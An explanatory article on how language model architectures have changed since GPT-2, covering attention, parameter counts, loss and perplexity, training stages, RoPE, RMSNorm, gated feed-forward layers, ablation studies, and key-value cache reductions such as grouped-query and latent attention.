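# Why language model architectures have changed little since GPT-2 while training methods have advanced

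## The GPT-2 design and the stages of training a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Repeatedly choosing a likely piece, appending it and running the network again produces writing. Almost every such model with a public design is a transformer, a kind of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced for machine translation. GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is the closest thing today's models have to a common ancestor. Although OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs and made rudimentary attempts at translation, question answering and summarization (*Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI, 2019).

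Models descended from that design now write working software and solve science problems. Their training has changed a great deal, but their architecture, as far as outsiders can tell, has changed much less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the networks behind their leading products, so claims about "frontier" architecture rest largely on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

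### One token's path through GPT-2

OpenAI trained models of four sizes with this design. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses the name GPT-2 only for the largest, which has a stack of 48 blocks and represents each token as a vector (an ordered list) of 1,600 numbers. As an example, this section follows the last word of "The cat sat on the" through that model.

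A tokenizer, a fixed procedure outside the network, first splits the text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, or single characters. OpenAI built GPT-2's tokenizer by starting with the 256 possible values of a byte and merging the most frequent neighbouring pair, 50,000 times. Adding a marker for the end of a document brought the vocabulary to 50,257 entries. Radford and colleagues barred merges between letters and punctuation, because otherwise "dog." and "dog!" would each take up an entry. The tokenizer can encode any string, though an unusual word may take several tokens. In the example, every word is a single token, and "the" is token number five.

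The network holds a table with one row of 1,600 learned numbers for every vocabulary entry, and it looks up the row for "the". That row is the token's embedding. It then adds a second vector of the same length, which stands for "fifth position". Adding the two looks crude, but attention by itself takes no notice of word order, so something has to supply it. Vaswani and colleagues had used fixed sine and cosine waves for the purpose. They also tried learned position vectors, got nearly identical results, and kept the waves in the hope that a model could then handle longer texts than it had trained on. GPT-2 has learned position vectors, 1,024 of them. A 1,025th token has no vector, so 1,024 tokens is the most GPT-2 can take in at once. (Most newer models encode position differently.)

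The sum of the two is the start of a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, and it travels up through all 48 blocks. No block overwrites it. Each block computes two corrections and adds them on:

x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

x ← x + FeedForward(Norm(x))

Norm is layer normalization, which shifts and rescales the 1,600 numbers to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then applies a learned scale and shift. This keeps the inputs to each layer at a reasonable size no matter how many corrections are added.

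Attention is the layer in which a token gathers information from the tokens before it. Vaswani and colleagues defined it this way:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. A query works like a search term, a key like a label to match it against, and a value like the content filed under that label. Stacking these vectors for all the tokens gives the matrices Q, K and V. The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of tokens, which is high when the query and key point in similar directions. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total for its row, giving positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of the values. For "the" in the example, much of the weight might fall on "sat" and "on", since they best indicate what sort of word should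 follow.

The remaining term, √dₖ, is there to help training. dₖ is the length of a query or key, 64 in GPT-2. If the entries of both are independent with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance 64, so a typical score is around 8 in size. Take three scores of 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by √dₖ, which is 8, turns them into 2, 1 and 0, and softmax gives them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Without the division, the top token would take 99.97% of the weight. A small change in the scores would then barely change the result, so the gradients used in training would be close to zero. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled attention did worse with long keys.

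GPT-2 adds a mask, as the output half of the translation model did. The network sets every score that points to a later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. So "cat" can draw only on "The" and itself. The mask hides the token that the network has to predict at each position, so one pass over 1,024 tokens yields 1,024 predictions to learn from. Each block runs 25 of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and produces its own 64-number slice of the result. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that a single head would average together kinds of information that are better kept separate. A fourth matrix mixes the heads' outputs into one vector of 1,600 numbers.

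The feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately. One matrix expands the 1,600 numbers to 6,400, a simple function pushes the negative ones towards zero, and a second matrix reduces the result back to 1,600. After the 48th block, the network normalizes the running vector once more and compares it with every row of the embedding table. This produces 50,257 scores, which a final softmax turns into probabilities. "Mat" and "floor" each get some probability, and "of" gets almost none.

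### Where the 1.56 billion parameters sit

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In each block, the four attention matrices together have 4d² parameters and the two feed-forward matrices have 8d², where d is the vector length of 1,600. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this total, 12d² per block, to measure model size, leaving out the embeddings.

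| Part | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, one block | 4d² | 10.2 million |
| Feed-forward layer, one block | 8d² | 20.5 million |
| All 48 blocks | 48 × 12d² | 1,474.6 million |
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × d | 80.4 million |
| Position vectors | 1,024 × d | 1.6 million |
| Normalization and constant offsets | | 1.0 million |
| Total | | 1,557.6 million |

The output step reuses the embedding table, so it adds no parameters. The 12d² rule is close for the smallest version, which has 12 blocks and a d of 768. It predicts 7,077,888 parameters per block, and *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) gives the exact count as 7,087,872. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which reproduces the small model from scratch, gives its total as 124,439,808 parameters.

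The original paper gives different parameter counts, 117 million for the small model and 1,542 million for the large one. OpenAI said in a note beside the released code that these were mistakes, and its follow-up post six months after the announcement put the large model at 1,558 million. The table also shows that two-thirds of each block's parameters are in the feed-forward layer, which matters for later designs that split this layer into parts and run only a few of them per token.

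### Text, loss and perplexity

Radford and colleagues wanted varied training text because they expected a broad enough sample of writing to contain demonstrations of many tasks. For example, a writer might quote a French politician and then translate the quotation, and a model can better predict the next words if it recognizes that they are a translation. Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages, contained too much junk, so they relied on Reddit users to filter for quality and collected pages from links that had earned at least three points on the site. The resulting dataset, WebText, held a little over 8 million documents. They removed Wikipedia because so many language tests draw on it.

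*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes training on this text as a loop. The network starts with random parameters and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training algorithm measures the error, works backwards through the network to find which way to adjust each parameter to reduce it, and makes a small adjustment. The network then predicts again with the new parameters, and the process repeats.

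The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For each token, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average penalty. If a model gives the right token probabilities of 50%, 50%, 12.5% and 12.5% at four positions, the penalties are 0.69, 0.69, 2.08 and 2.08, which average 1.39. This loss is equal to minus the natural logarithm of 25%, the geometric mean of the four probabilities (the fourth root of their product). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 4 here, the same as for a model that always splits its probability equally among four tokens, one of which is right.

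With base-2 logarithms, the same penalties are 1, 1, 3 and 3 bits, an average of 2. Greene points out that this is the smallest space in which anyone with the same model could store the text and recover it exactly. Predicting text and compressing it are therefore the same problem, which is why Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, can describe the core of modern AI as training a compressor.

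An untrained network that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary equal probability would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8. A good score depends on the text. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage that a person can complete only with at least 50 tokens of context, the best earlier perplexity was 99.8 and GPT-2 reached 8.6. This raised the probability of the typical right answer from 1% to about 12%. GPT-2's four sizes, from smallest to largest, scored 35.1, 15.6, 10.9 and 8.6 with the same design. Even the largest was still improving on text held back from training when OpenAI stopped, so there was evidently more to gain from larger models and longer training.

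Perplexities are comparable only when measured on the same text and over the same units. Perplexity per word is a different quantity from perplexity per token, and a model with a larger vocabulary has longer tokens to predict.

### What training costs

Kaplan and colleagues also gave the usual estimate of training computation:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on real numbers. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, which makes 2. The backward pass, which finds the nudges, takes about twice as many and adds the other 4.

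Kaplan and colleagues' larger version of WebText has 22.9 billion tokens in 96 gigabytes, so the original 40 gigabytes should hold about 9.5 billion tokens. Training the 1.47 billion parameters in GPT-2's blocks on one pass over those tokens takes about 8.4 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations, or about a day on a machine that does 10¹⁵ per second.

The formula leaves out the computation needed for attention scores, which grows with the length of the text. For GPT-2's 1,024 tokens this adds only about 5%, so it can safely be ignored. With a context a hundred times longer, ordinary attention would take several times as much computation as everything in the formula, and a good deal of later design work aims to avoid this.

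### The stages of training today

GPT-2 was trained in one stage, while current models go through several in a fairly standard order. *2025 LLM Year in Review*, by OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy (2025), lists pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as the settled recipe of the preceding years, with one new stage added. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

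Pretraining is the same kind of training GPT-2 had, but on far more text. It produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use because it continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more exam-style questions. Many developers now finish pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Sebastian Raschka calls this "mid-training" and describes it as the field's main focus in 2024, though he still treats pretraining as the foundation for everything else.

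In supervised fine-tuning, developers assemble examples of requests with good responses, and the model learns to imitate them. It trains in much the same way as before, by predicting the next token. It learns that a question calls for an answer and what form an assistant's reply takes. Karpathy dates the current form of this stage to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from about 2022.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback dates from the same period. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Here, human raters compare answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and that network then scores thousands of the model's attempts. This stage strongly influences the model's tone, its helpfulness and its habit of declining dangerous requests. Karpathy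 estimates that both this stage and supervised fine-tuning are short and take relatively little computation.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program that checks the model's answers on tasks such as mathematics problems or code that must pass tests. Such a program is hard to exploit, so this stage of training can run far longer. Microsoft AI (2026) reports tuning the reinforcement learning of its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, for steady gains over many thousands of steps.

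Loss covers only pretraining, the first of these stages. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling work and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss predicts how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. It does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, where the model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ enormously in what they can do.

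### Where architecture ends and training begins

A network's architecture is which layers it has, how they connect and what each computes. A developer can also change four other things. The optimizer is the rule that turns the measured errors into adjustments of the parameters. Data is the text, including how it is chosen and ordered. Scale is the number of parameters and the amount of computation. Post-training is everything done after the base model is trained. As a rough test, if you received the finished parameters in a file, the architecture would be whatever you needed to know about the layers to run them, and training would be how the parameters got their values.

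It makes more sense to treat the number of blocks and the vector length as scale, although by that test they would count as architecture. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss depended heavily on a network's total size but, within wide limits, hardly at all on its proportions. Their network with 6 blocks and vectors of 4,288 numbers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 blocks and vectors of 1,600 numbers.

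Other changes involve both architecture and training. Vaswani and colleagues normalized after adding each layer's output to the running vector, and Radford and colleagues moved normalization to the layer's input. This move is architectural because it alters what the finished network computes, but the reason for it lies in training. Raschka recounts a 2020 finding by Xiong and colleagues that the GPT-2 placement gives better-behaved error signals at the start of training and can do without the careful warm-up that the older placement needs. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, have since moved normalization again, also to keep training stable.

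Dropout is part of GPT-2's layers, but it operates only during training. It sets a random fraction of the numbers to zero to stop the network from memorizing its examples. Most developers have since left it out, probably because a model that sees each token only once has little chance to memorize, as Raschka suggests in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*. Its absence shows up in a diagram of the architecture, but the change is to the training method. GPT-2's initial weights were also chosen to help training. In the layers that write to the running vector, OpenAI shrank the initial weights, to about a tenth of their usual size in the 48-block model, to keep 96 successive additions from making the vector too large.

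Credit is hard to assign when a change to the network saves money. A cheaper form of attention may leave the loss unchanged for a given number of training tokens while reducing the cost per token. The developer then spends the savings on a larger model or a longer training run, and the improvement is recorded as a gain from scale.

### The question and four answers to it

A strong model of 2026 can do far more than GPT-2. Practitioners give four main answers to how much of the difference comes from the network and how much from its training, and most would accept that the other answers are partly right.

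One view is that the network has kept its GPT-2 form and has improved since then through greater scale and small refinements. Raschka compared GPT-2 with gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025, and at first glance saw little that was new. He guessed that most gains came from data and adjustments to algorithms, but called this speculation.

Another view is that the network has changed a good deal in attention and the feed-forward layer, the parts that determine what a model costs to run. In *LLMs are complicated now*, Ian Barber recalls that the work at Meta that led to its Llama models used a clean stack of repeated modules, and he finds today's open models far from clean.

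Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, emphasizes pretraining and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces. The newest evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's own record. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from that record that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

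Karpathy attributes most of the laboratories' progress in 2025 to reinforcement learning after pretraining. They trained models of about the same size as before but ran reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) for much longer.

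## The view that the network has kept its GPT-2 form

Sebastian Raschka, who draws diagrams of published language models, makes the fullest case that the network has hardly changed. By September 2026 he had collected 102 models, including GPT-2, in his *LLM Architecture Gallery*. He notes how similar GPT-2 still is in structure to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, large open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and asks whether developers are "simply polishing the same architectural foundations". Several of his examples suggest that they are. Mistral 3 Large, the French developer Mistral's flagship of December 2025, has the same architecture as DeepSeek V3, except that its feed-forward layers have half as many parts, each twice the size. "So, why change what ain't broke?" Raschka writes. He thinks much of the difference between models now comes from training and from how they use extra computation when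 answering.

Google's Gemma models are better evidence, because their results improved while the network stayed nearly the same. Gemma 4, released in April 2026, has 31 billion parameters, and its published design looks almost the same as that of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. It ranks level with a far larger Qwen model on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better answer. Raschka warns that developers can game such leaderboards, but Gemma 4 was also clearly ahead of Gemma 3 on the other benchmarks he plotted. With size and design nearly fixed, most of the improvement has to come from training.

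People who hold this view usually attribute the rest of the improvement since GPT-2 to scale and training. *Transformer++* lists adjustments that at least three of five strong open models had adopted by 2024, but notes that changes to data, computing clusters and post-training have mattered much more than anything on the list. It adds that many of the adjustments mainly make a model cheaper to run. Raschka guesses that competing laboratories ended up with one basic design because staff move between them and because nobody had shown that a rival design could match the transformer at the largest sizes.

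### The parts that developers replaced

GPT-2 marks word order by adding one of 1,024 learned vectors to each token's embedding. Since Meta released its first Llama model in 2023, most developers have used rotary position embedding (RoPE), a method from 2021 that adds nothing to the running vector. It rotates the queries and keys inside each attention layer. Take the 64 numbers of a query as 32 pairs, and picture each pair as an arrow on a flat sheet. RoPE turns the arrow by an angle of mθ, where m is the token's position and θ is a constant that differs from pair to pair. It does the same to the keys. One pair then contributes this much to the attention score between a query at position m and a key at position n:

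|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

Here |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two arrows, and φ is the angle between them before any turning. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) gives the same result in complex numbers, where turning an arrow is one multiplication. The result depends on the positions only through their difference. So "the" at position 5 relates to "on" at position 4 just as it would at positions 905 and 904, and the model does not have to learn the relation separately for each place in the text. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) points out that the rotation also leaves the length of each arrow unchanged.

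RoPE has no fixed table of positions, so it sets no hard limit on the length of a text. Models still handle distances much longer than those in their training text badly, so developers rescale RoPE's angles to extend the range. Qwen3, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, can be extended from 32,000 to 131,000 tokens this way. The first measurements of quality showed modest gains. According to *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024), a model with RoPE learned faster in pretraining than BERT, Google's widely used 2018 language model, and clearly beat it on three of six datasets.

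The change from LayerNorm, GPT-2's normalization, to RMSNorm is simpler:

LayerNorm(x) = g × (x − mean) / (standard deviation) + b

RMSNorm(x) = g × x / √(mean of x²)

The scale g and the shift b are learned. Before these are applied, LayerNorm turns the numbers 1 and 7 into −1 and 1, while RMSNorm turns them into 0.2 and 1.4. RMSNorm keeps the numbers to a reasonable size without centring them. It also computes one statistic across the vector instead of two, which reduces communication within the chip. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) found that RMSNorm lowered the final loss of a transformer with 223 million parameters from 1.838 to 1.821 and raised its training speed by 5%.

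The feed-forward layer changed more. In GPT-2, a curve called GELU acts on each number between the widening matrix and the narrowing one. Most newer models have a gated version, usually SwiGLU:

GPT-2: FeedForward(x) = W₂ GELU(W₁x)

SwiGLU: FeedForward(x) = W₃ (Swish(W₁x) × W₂x)

The multiplication sign in the second formula means entry by entry, so one widened copy of the vector controls how much of the other gets through. GELU and Swish are similar curves. GELU is ½x[1 + erf(x/√2)], where erf is an integral of the bell curve, and Swish is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For an input of 1 they give 0.84 and 0.73. Raschka thinks Swish replaced GELU because it takes slightly less computation, and attributes most reported differences in quality to noise.

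Narang and colleagues' results show the effects of the curve and the gate separately. Their baseline used ReLU, a simple curve that sets negative numbers to zero. Changing only the curve did not lower the final loss, which was 1.838 with ReLU, 1.838 with GELU and 1.847 with Swish. Adding the gate lowered it to 1.789 with Swish (SwiGLU) and to 1.798 with no curve at all, so most of the gain came from multiplying two copies of the vector together. The full drop of 0.049 from ReLU to SwiGLU lowers perplexity by about 5%. Going from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest cut perplexity by three-quarters on LAMBADA, but that is a different test, so the comparison is rough.

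A gated feed-forward layer has three matrices where GPT-2's has two, so developers make it narrower to compensate. The typical modern baseline in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) widens vectors of 2,048 numbers to 5,632, where GPT-2's proportions would give 8,192. The three matrices have 34.6 million parameters in total, against 33.6 million for the older layout, so the gated layer is only about 3% larger.

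Later models have mostly removed two other parts, dropout and biases, without replacing them. Raschka saw no benefit from dropout in his small reproductions of GPT-2, and he cites a 2025 experiment on a model with 1.4 billion parameters in which dropout made results worse when training passed over the text only once. A bias is a vector of constants that each GPT-2 layer adds after multiplying by a matrix. In GPT-2, a bias on the keys has no effect because it adds the same amount to every score that a given query produces, and softmax ignores any amount added to all the scores alike. RoPE prevents this exact cancellation because it rotates the bias by a different angle at each position, but the tests Raschka cites found little difference with or without biases. OpenAI kept biases in the attention layers of gpt-oss. Raschka had not seen that since GPT-2, although *Transformer++* also lists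 attention biases in Qwen2.5.

Developers have not settled on where to put the normalization. Four arrangements are in the record, shown here for the attention layer:

Original transformer: x ← Norm(x + Attention(x))

GPT-2: x ← x + Attention(Norm(x))

OLMo 2: x ← x + Norm(Attention(x))

Gemma 3: x ← x + Norm(Attention(Norm(x)))

In the original arrangement, every block rescales the whole running vector. In the other three, normalization affects only the correction that a layer adds to that vector. OLMo 2's developers reported steadier training with their arrangement, but they changed the placement and added another kind of normalization in the same comparison, so Raschka could not tell how much the placement contributed. Raschka likes Gemma's arrangement because a little extra normalization adds very little computation and can't do much harm.

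OLMo 2's other addition was query-key normalization, or QK-norm, which applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys before RoPE rotates them. GPT-2 divides its attention scores by √dₖ to keep them moderate, but this works only while the entries of the queries and keys stay near their initial size, which training doesn't guarantee. Before any learned rescaling, QK-norm gives every query and key of 64 numbers a length of 8, so their dot product is at most 64, which the division brings down to 8. Zhao and colleagues found that QK-norm raised average benchmark accuracy by half a percentage point in a model with 1.2 billion parameters and by 1.4 points in one with 3 billion. Raschka noted that Cohere left it out of its small model Tiny Aya for reasons to do with long texts.

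### GPT-2 beside two later models

Two models show the combined extent of these replacements. They are gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's 2025 open-weight models, and Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot released the weights of its successor, K3.1 Pro, in November. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, found that the main change to attention in K3.1 Pro affects 24 of the 93 layers, so one column can cover both K3 and K3.1 Pro.

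| Part | GPT-2 (2019) | gpt-oss-20b (2025) | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 48 blocks | 24 blocks | 93 blocks |
| Gathering information from earlier tokens | Attention over all of them | Attention, limited to 128 tokens in every other block | 69 blocks update a fixed-size summary; 24 use attention |
| Word order | Learned vectors | RoPE | No position encoding |
| Feed-forward layer | One layer with GELU | 32 SwiGLU parts, 4 of which run per token | 896 parts, 16 of which run per token |
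| Path up the stack | Running sum | Running sum | Weighted mix of earlier blocks' outputs |

The gpt-oss column also does not show the switch to RMSNorm, the removal of dropout, or the attention heads that share keys and values to save memory. A reader who knows GPT-2 would still recognize every layer in gpt-oss. Each block still has attention followed by a feed-forward layer, and both add their results to a running vector. Kimi K3 also keeps this order but changes much of what the layers compute.

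### Why most proposed changes went nowhere

Researchers proposed many changes to the transformer in its first few years, but by 2021 the most widely used models had adopted few of them. Narang and colleagues at Google investigated why. One possibility was that the original was close to perfect, and another was that the improvements appeared only in the settings where their inventors had tested them.

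They rebuilt more than 40 variants of the same 223-million-parameter transformer in a single codebase. Each variant matched the original's parameter count or its number of operations, and with few exceptions the training settings were the same. The models learned to fill in missing stretches of web text for 524,288 steps of 65,536 tokens, or about 34 billion tokens. They then trained the models further on language understanding, summarizing news and answering questions from memory, and separately trained versions from scratch to translate English into German.

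Most of the changes did not help. Those that did were mostly small, such as RMSNorm and the gated feed-forward layer, or they used more parameters, ran more slowly, or were first developed in the codebase the team was using. This last group suggests that a method's success depends on undocumented details of the surrounding code.

Narang and colleagues checked whether flaws in their own experiments could explain why the variants had not done better. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques to check for mistakes in their code. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the reimplementation was correct. The researchers also tuned one variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly, to see whether fixed settings had put the variants at a disadvantage. Only 2 of 25 configurations beat the first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265 early in training, still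 worse than the plain transformer's 2.182. But tuning one variant is weak evidence for a claim about dozens of methods. The standard settings had been worked out for the standard network, which gives it some advantage in any test of this kind.

The study is now dated, because its models were tiny by present standards, had the two-part design built for translation, and predate the spread of RoPE. Zhao and colleagues at Tencent updated it in May 2026 by testing 19 changes, most of them newer. (They count 20, including the unmodified baseline.) Each model had 1.2 billion parameters, was trained on 23 billion tokens, and was scored by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Three baseline runs that differed only in their random starting points and data order scored between 48.2% and 48.5%, so Zhao and colleagues treat a gain of less than about half a point as luck.

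Of the 19 changes Zhao and colleagues tested, six seemed to help, six seemed to hurt, and seven had effects too small to distinguish from this noise. With 19 comparisons, some changes will seem to help by chance, and only two gains remained after a correction for this. One came from Softpick, which gives a weight of zero to any token that would otherwise get less than an equal share of attention. The other came from normalizing before attention but after the feed-forward layer. At 3 billion parameters, training with that second arrangement broke down at about the same point in all three attempts.

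The results at 3 billion parameters support small refinements more than the paper's title suggests. Seven promising changes trained successfully at that size, and all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They were compared with the same baseline run, so an unlucky run would make them all look better, but the gaps are several times the variation seen at the smaller size. QK-norm combined with a gated feed-forward layer scored highest.

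The same study shows that measuring only loss can miss a harmful change. When Zhao and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that scores each token independently, loss rose by just 2.4%, but benchmark accuracy fell by 16 points.

Neither study provides much evidence about very large models. Zhao and colleagues found that attention residuals, the weighted mix in the last row of the table, lowered accuracy by 6 points at 1.2 billion parameters and nearly 7 at 3 billion. Moonshot used attention residuals in a model of 2.8 trillion parameters and, according to Raschka, found small but consistent improvements in loss and later performance, for about 4% more training cost. Zhao and colleagues tested one variant of the method with a fixed recipe, and they accept that some of the changes that failed in their tests may help at sizes they could not reach.

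### What outsiders know about closed models

All of this evidence comes from published designs, and the designs of the strongest models are unpublished. A closed laboratory could have replaced its attention layers two years ago without disclosing it.

Even published details can go unnoticed. In the 2020 GPT-3 paper, OpenAI wrote that it used "the same model and architecture as GPT-2", except that some layers, in an alternating pattern, let a token attend only to part of the text. Raschka, who studies these designs closely, learned of the exception in 2025 from OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss. The gpt-oss models are OpenAI's most direct disclosure since GPT-2, but OpenAI had no reason to build its free models the same way as its paid ones. Google's Gemma likewise gives only limited evidence of how Gemini is built.

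The rest is inferred, chiefly from how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag at three months on its combined index of benchmark results. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long ago closed models first reached the scores of today's open ones. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A closed laboratory with a far better network would probably have a longer lead, unless open developers are making up the difference in some other way, such as by training on closed models' answers.

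A short lag is weaker evidence that closed models still look like GPT-2, because the open model with the smallest gap in that comparison, K3.1 Pro, is also the one in the table that has moved furthest from GPT-2. Closed laboratories may have made similar changes, different ones, or few. Raschka's remark about staff moving between companies makes large secret differences less likely, but he offered it as speculation.

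### How much change "unchanged" allows

Whether the network has changed also depends on the level of detail. In broad outline, even Kimi K3 is a stack of blocks that first gather information across tokens and then process each token separately, but hardly any of GPT-2's code remains in newer models.

OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's open model from early 2025, clearly supports this view. Every block in its 7-billion-parameter version has ordinary multi-head attention followed by one feed-forward layer. The type and position of its normalization differ from GPT-2's, and it adds QK-norm. These changes don't alter the purpose of any layer, so OLMo 2 has kept the GPT-2 form in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

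Kimi K3 is hard to reconcile with this view. In 69 of its 93 blocks, it replaces attention with a fixed-size summary that it updates as each token arrives, so adding a token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. According to the developers behind SGLang, which is software for running language models, the model doesn't need RoPE because these sequential updates implicitly encode word order. In K3.1 Pro, the other 24 blocks use attention, but each query attends to at most 2,048 positions, which a learned component selects. A weighted mix also replaces the running sum that the other models in the table share.

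Kimi K3 differs from GPT-2 in which layers it has, how they connect and what each computes. Raschka's remark about polishing predates K3 and was about models like DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, which it describes reasonably well. It applies to K3 only if "architecture" means just the outline of the block. Most of K3's changes are meant to make it more efficient to run, and Raschka singles out attention residuals as the one new component that is not.

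*Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 2.5 times the overall scaling efficiency of Moonshot's earlier model K2, but that number reflects refined training and data recipes as well as the new layers, so it doesn't show how much the layers alone contributed.

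## The view that the network changed where running costs are decided

Some practitioners think the main changes to the network since 2019 have been those made to cut running costs, like most of the changes in Kimi K3. Ian Barber compares Meta's Llama 3 with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra of 2026, each among the best open models of its time. Across modern models in general, he finds grouped, compressed, sparse, linear and sliding-window versions of attention, and feed-forward layers that run only in part. He also finds routing, in which the network picks the parts that will process each token, nearly everywhere a designer could put it.

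Barber saw something similar in Meta's recommendation systems. Their basic design stayed simple for most of a decade, and the complexity came from adding capability while keeping the system cheap enough to serve. Speed, once optional, became necessary. A researcher can test a new kind of attention that runs 10% slower, but not one that runs ten times slower, so someone has to write fast code for an idea before anyone can tell whether it is good.

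His comparison starts from Llama 3, which already had most of the small refinements to GPT-2, and he worries mainly about the burden on engineers. But the same reasoning leads to a stronger claim, that GPT-2's layers would be too expensive for anyone to run at today's model sizes and text lengths. Some arithmetic supports this, starting with memory.

### The key-value cache

To generate each new token, every attention layer uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These never change, because the mask hides later tokens, so the software computes them once and stores them in a key-value cache. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes the cache's memory use as a potential bottleneck for models with long contexts.

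In the largest GPT-2, the 25 heads of a layer together produce 1,600 numbers of keys and 1,600 of values for every token. At two bytes per number, the cache for one token takes:

48 layers × 2 × 1,600 numbers × 2 bytes = 307,200 bytes, or 300 KiB

The cache for a full GPT-2 context of 1,024 tokens takes 300 MiB, about a tenth of the space the parameters take. Several open models now accept 1,048,576 tokens. With GPT-2's layers, a cache for that many tokens would take 322 GB, about a hundred times the size of the model. A company serving the model needs only one copy of the parameters for all its users, but a separate cache for every conversation.

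The chip also has to read the whole cache to produce each new token. At three terabytes per second, the reading alone would take over a tenth of a second. The arithmetic also grows with the number of earlier tokens. For each one, a layer does a multiplication and an addition for every number in the key to score it, and the same for every number in the value to blend it in, which makes 4 × 1,600 operations. Over 48 layers and a million tokens, that comes to 3.2 × 10¹¹ operations for one new token. The rest of the network needs about 3 × 10⁹.

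### Storing less for each token

Grouped-query attention keeps a separate query for every head but has several heads share one set of keys and values. If GPT-2's 25 heads shared in groups of five, its cache would shrink to 60 KiB per token. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the attention layers in the Nvidia model that Barber picked have 64 query heads and only two sets of keys and values, a 32-fold reduction.

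Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, stores a summary instead. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the steps. One learned matrix shrinks the token's running vector h to a much shorter vector c, and two others expand c into keys and values for all the heads:

c = W₁h (stored)

k = W₂c and v = W₃c (rebuilt from c)

The attention score is the product of a query q with W₂c, so the network can apply the transpose of W₂ to the query once and compare the result directly with the stored summaries, without rebuilding every key. RoPE would prevent this, because its rotation varies by position and would come between the query and W₂. DeepSeek therefore leaves these keys unrotated and stores a second, small key that carries the rotation and is shared by all the heads.

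In DeepSeek V3, the summary has 512 numbers and the small key has 64. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, the cache takes:

61 × (512 + 64) × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes

This matches the 70 KB per token that *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives for DeepSeek V3. The paper gives 192 to 328 KB for the grouped-query models it covers. Ordinary attention with V3's 128 heads of 128 numbers each would need 4 MB per token, 57 times as much. V3 has about 430 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but its cache per token is less than a quarter the size of GPT-2's.

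The evidence on whether these savings reduce quality is mixed. Raschka cites tests from the original grouped-query paper and from Llama 2 in which sharing keys and values did about as well as ordinary attention. In DeepSeek's tests for V2, grouped-query attention did worse than ordinary attention and latent attention did slightly better. DeepSeek was testing its own invention, but other laboratories have since adopted latent attention for very large models, which they would be unlikely to do if it clearly reduced quality.

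Latent attention is also harder to run well. The paper that gives the 70 KB figure could not show a benefit from latent attention in its own measurements, because of problems with how the serving software implemented it. This is the kind of problem Barber complains about.

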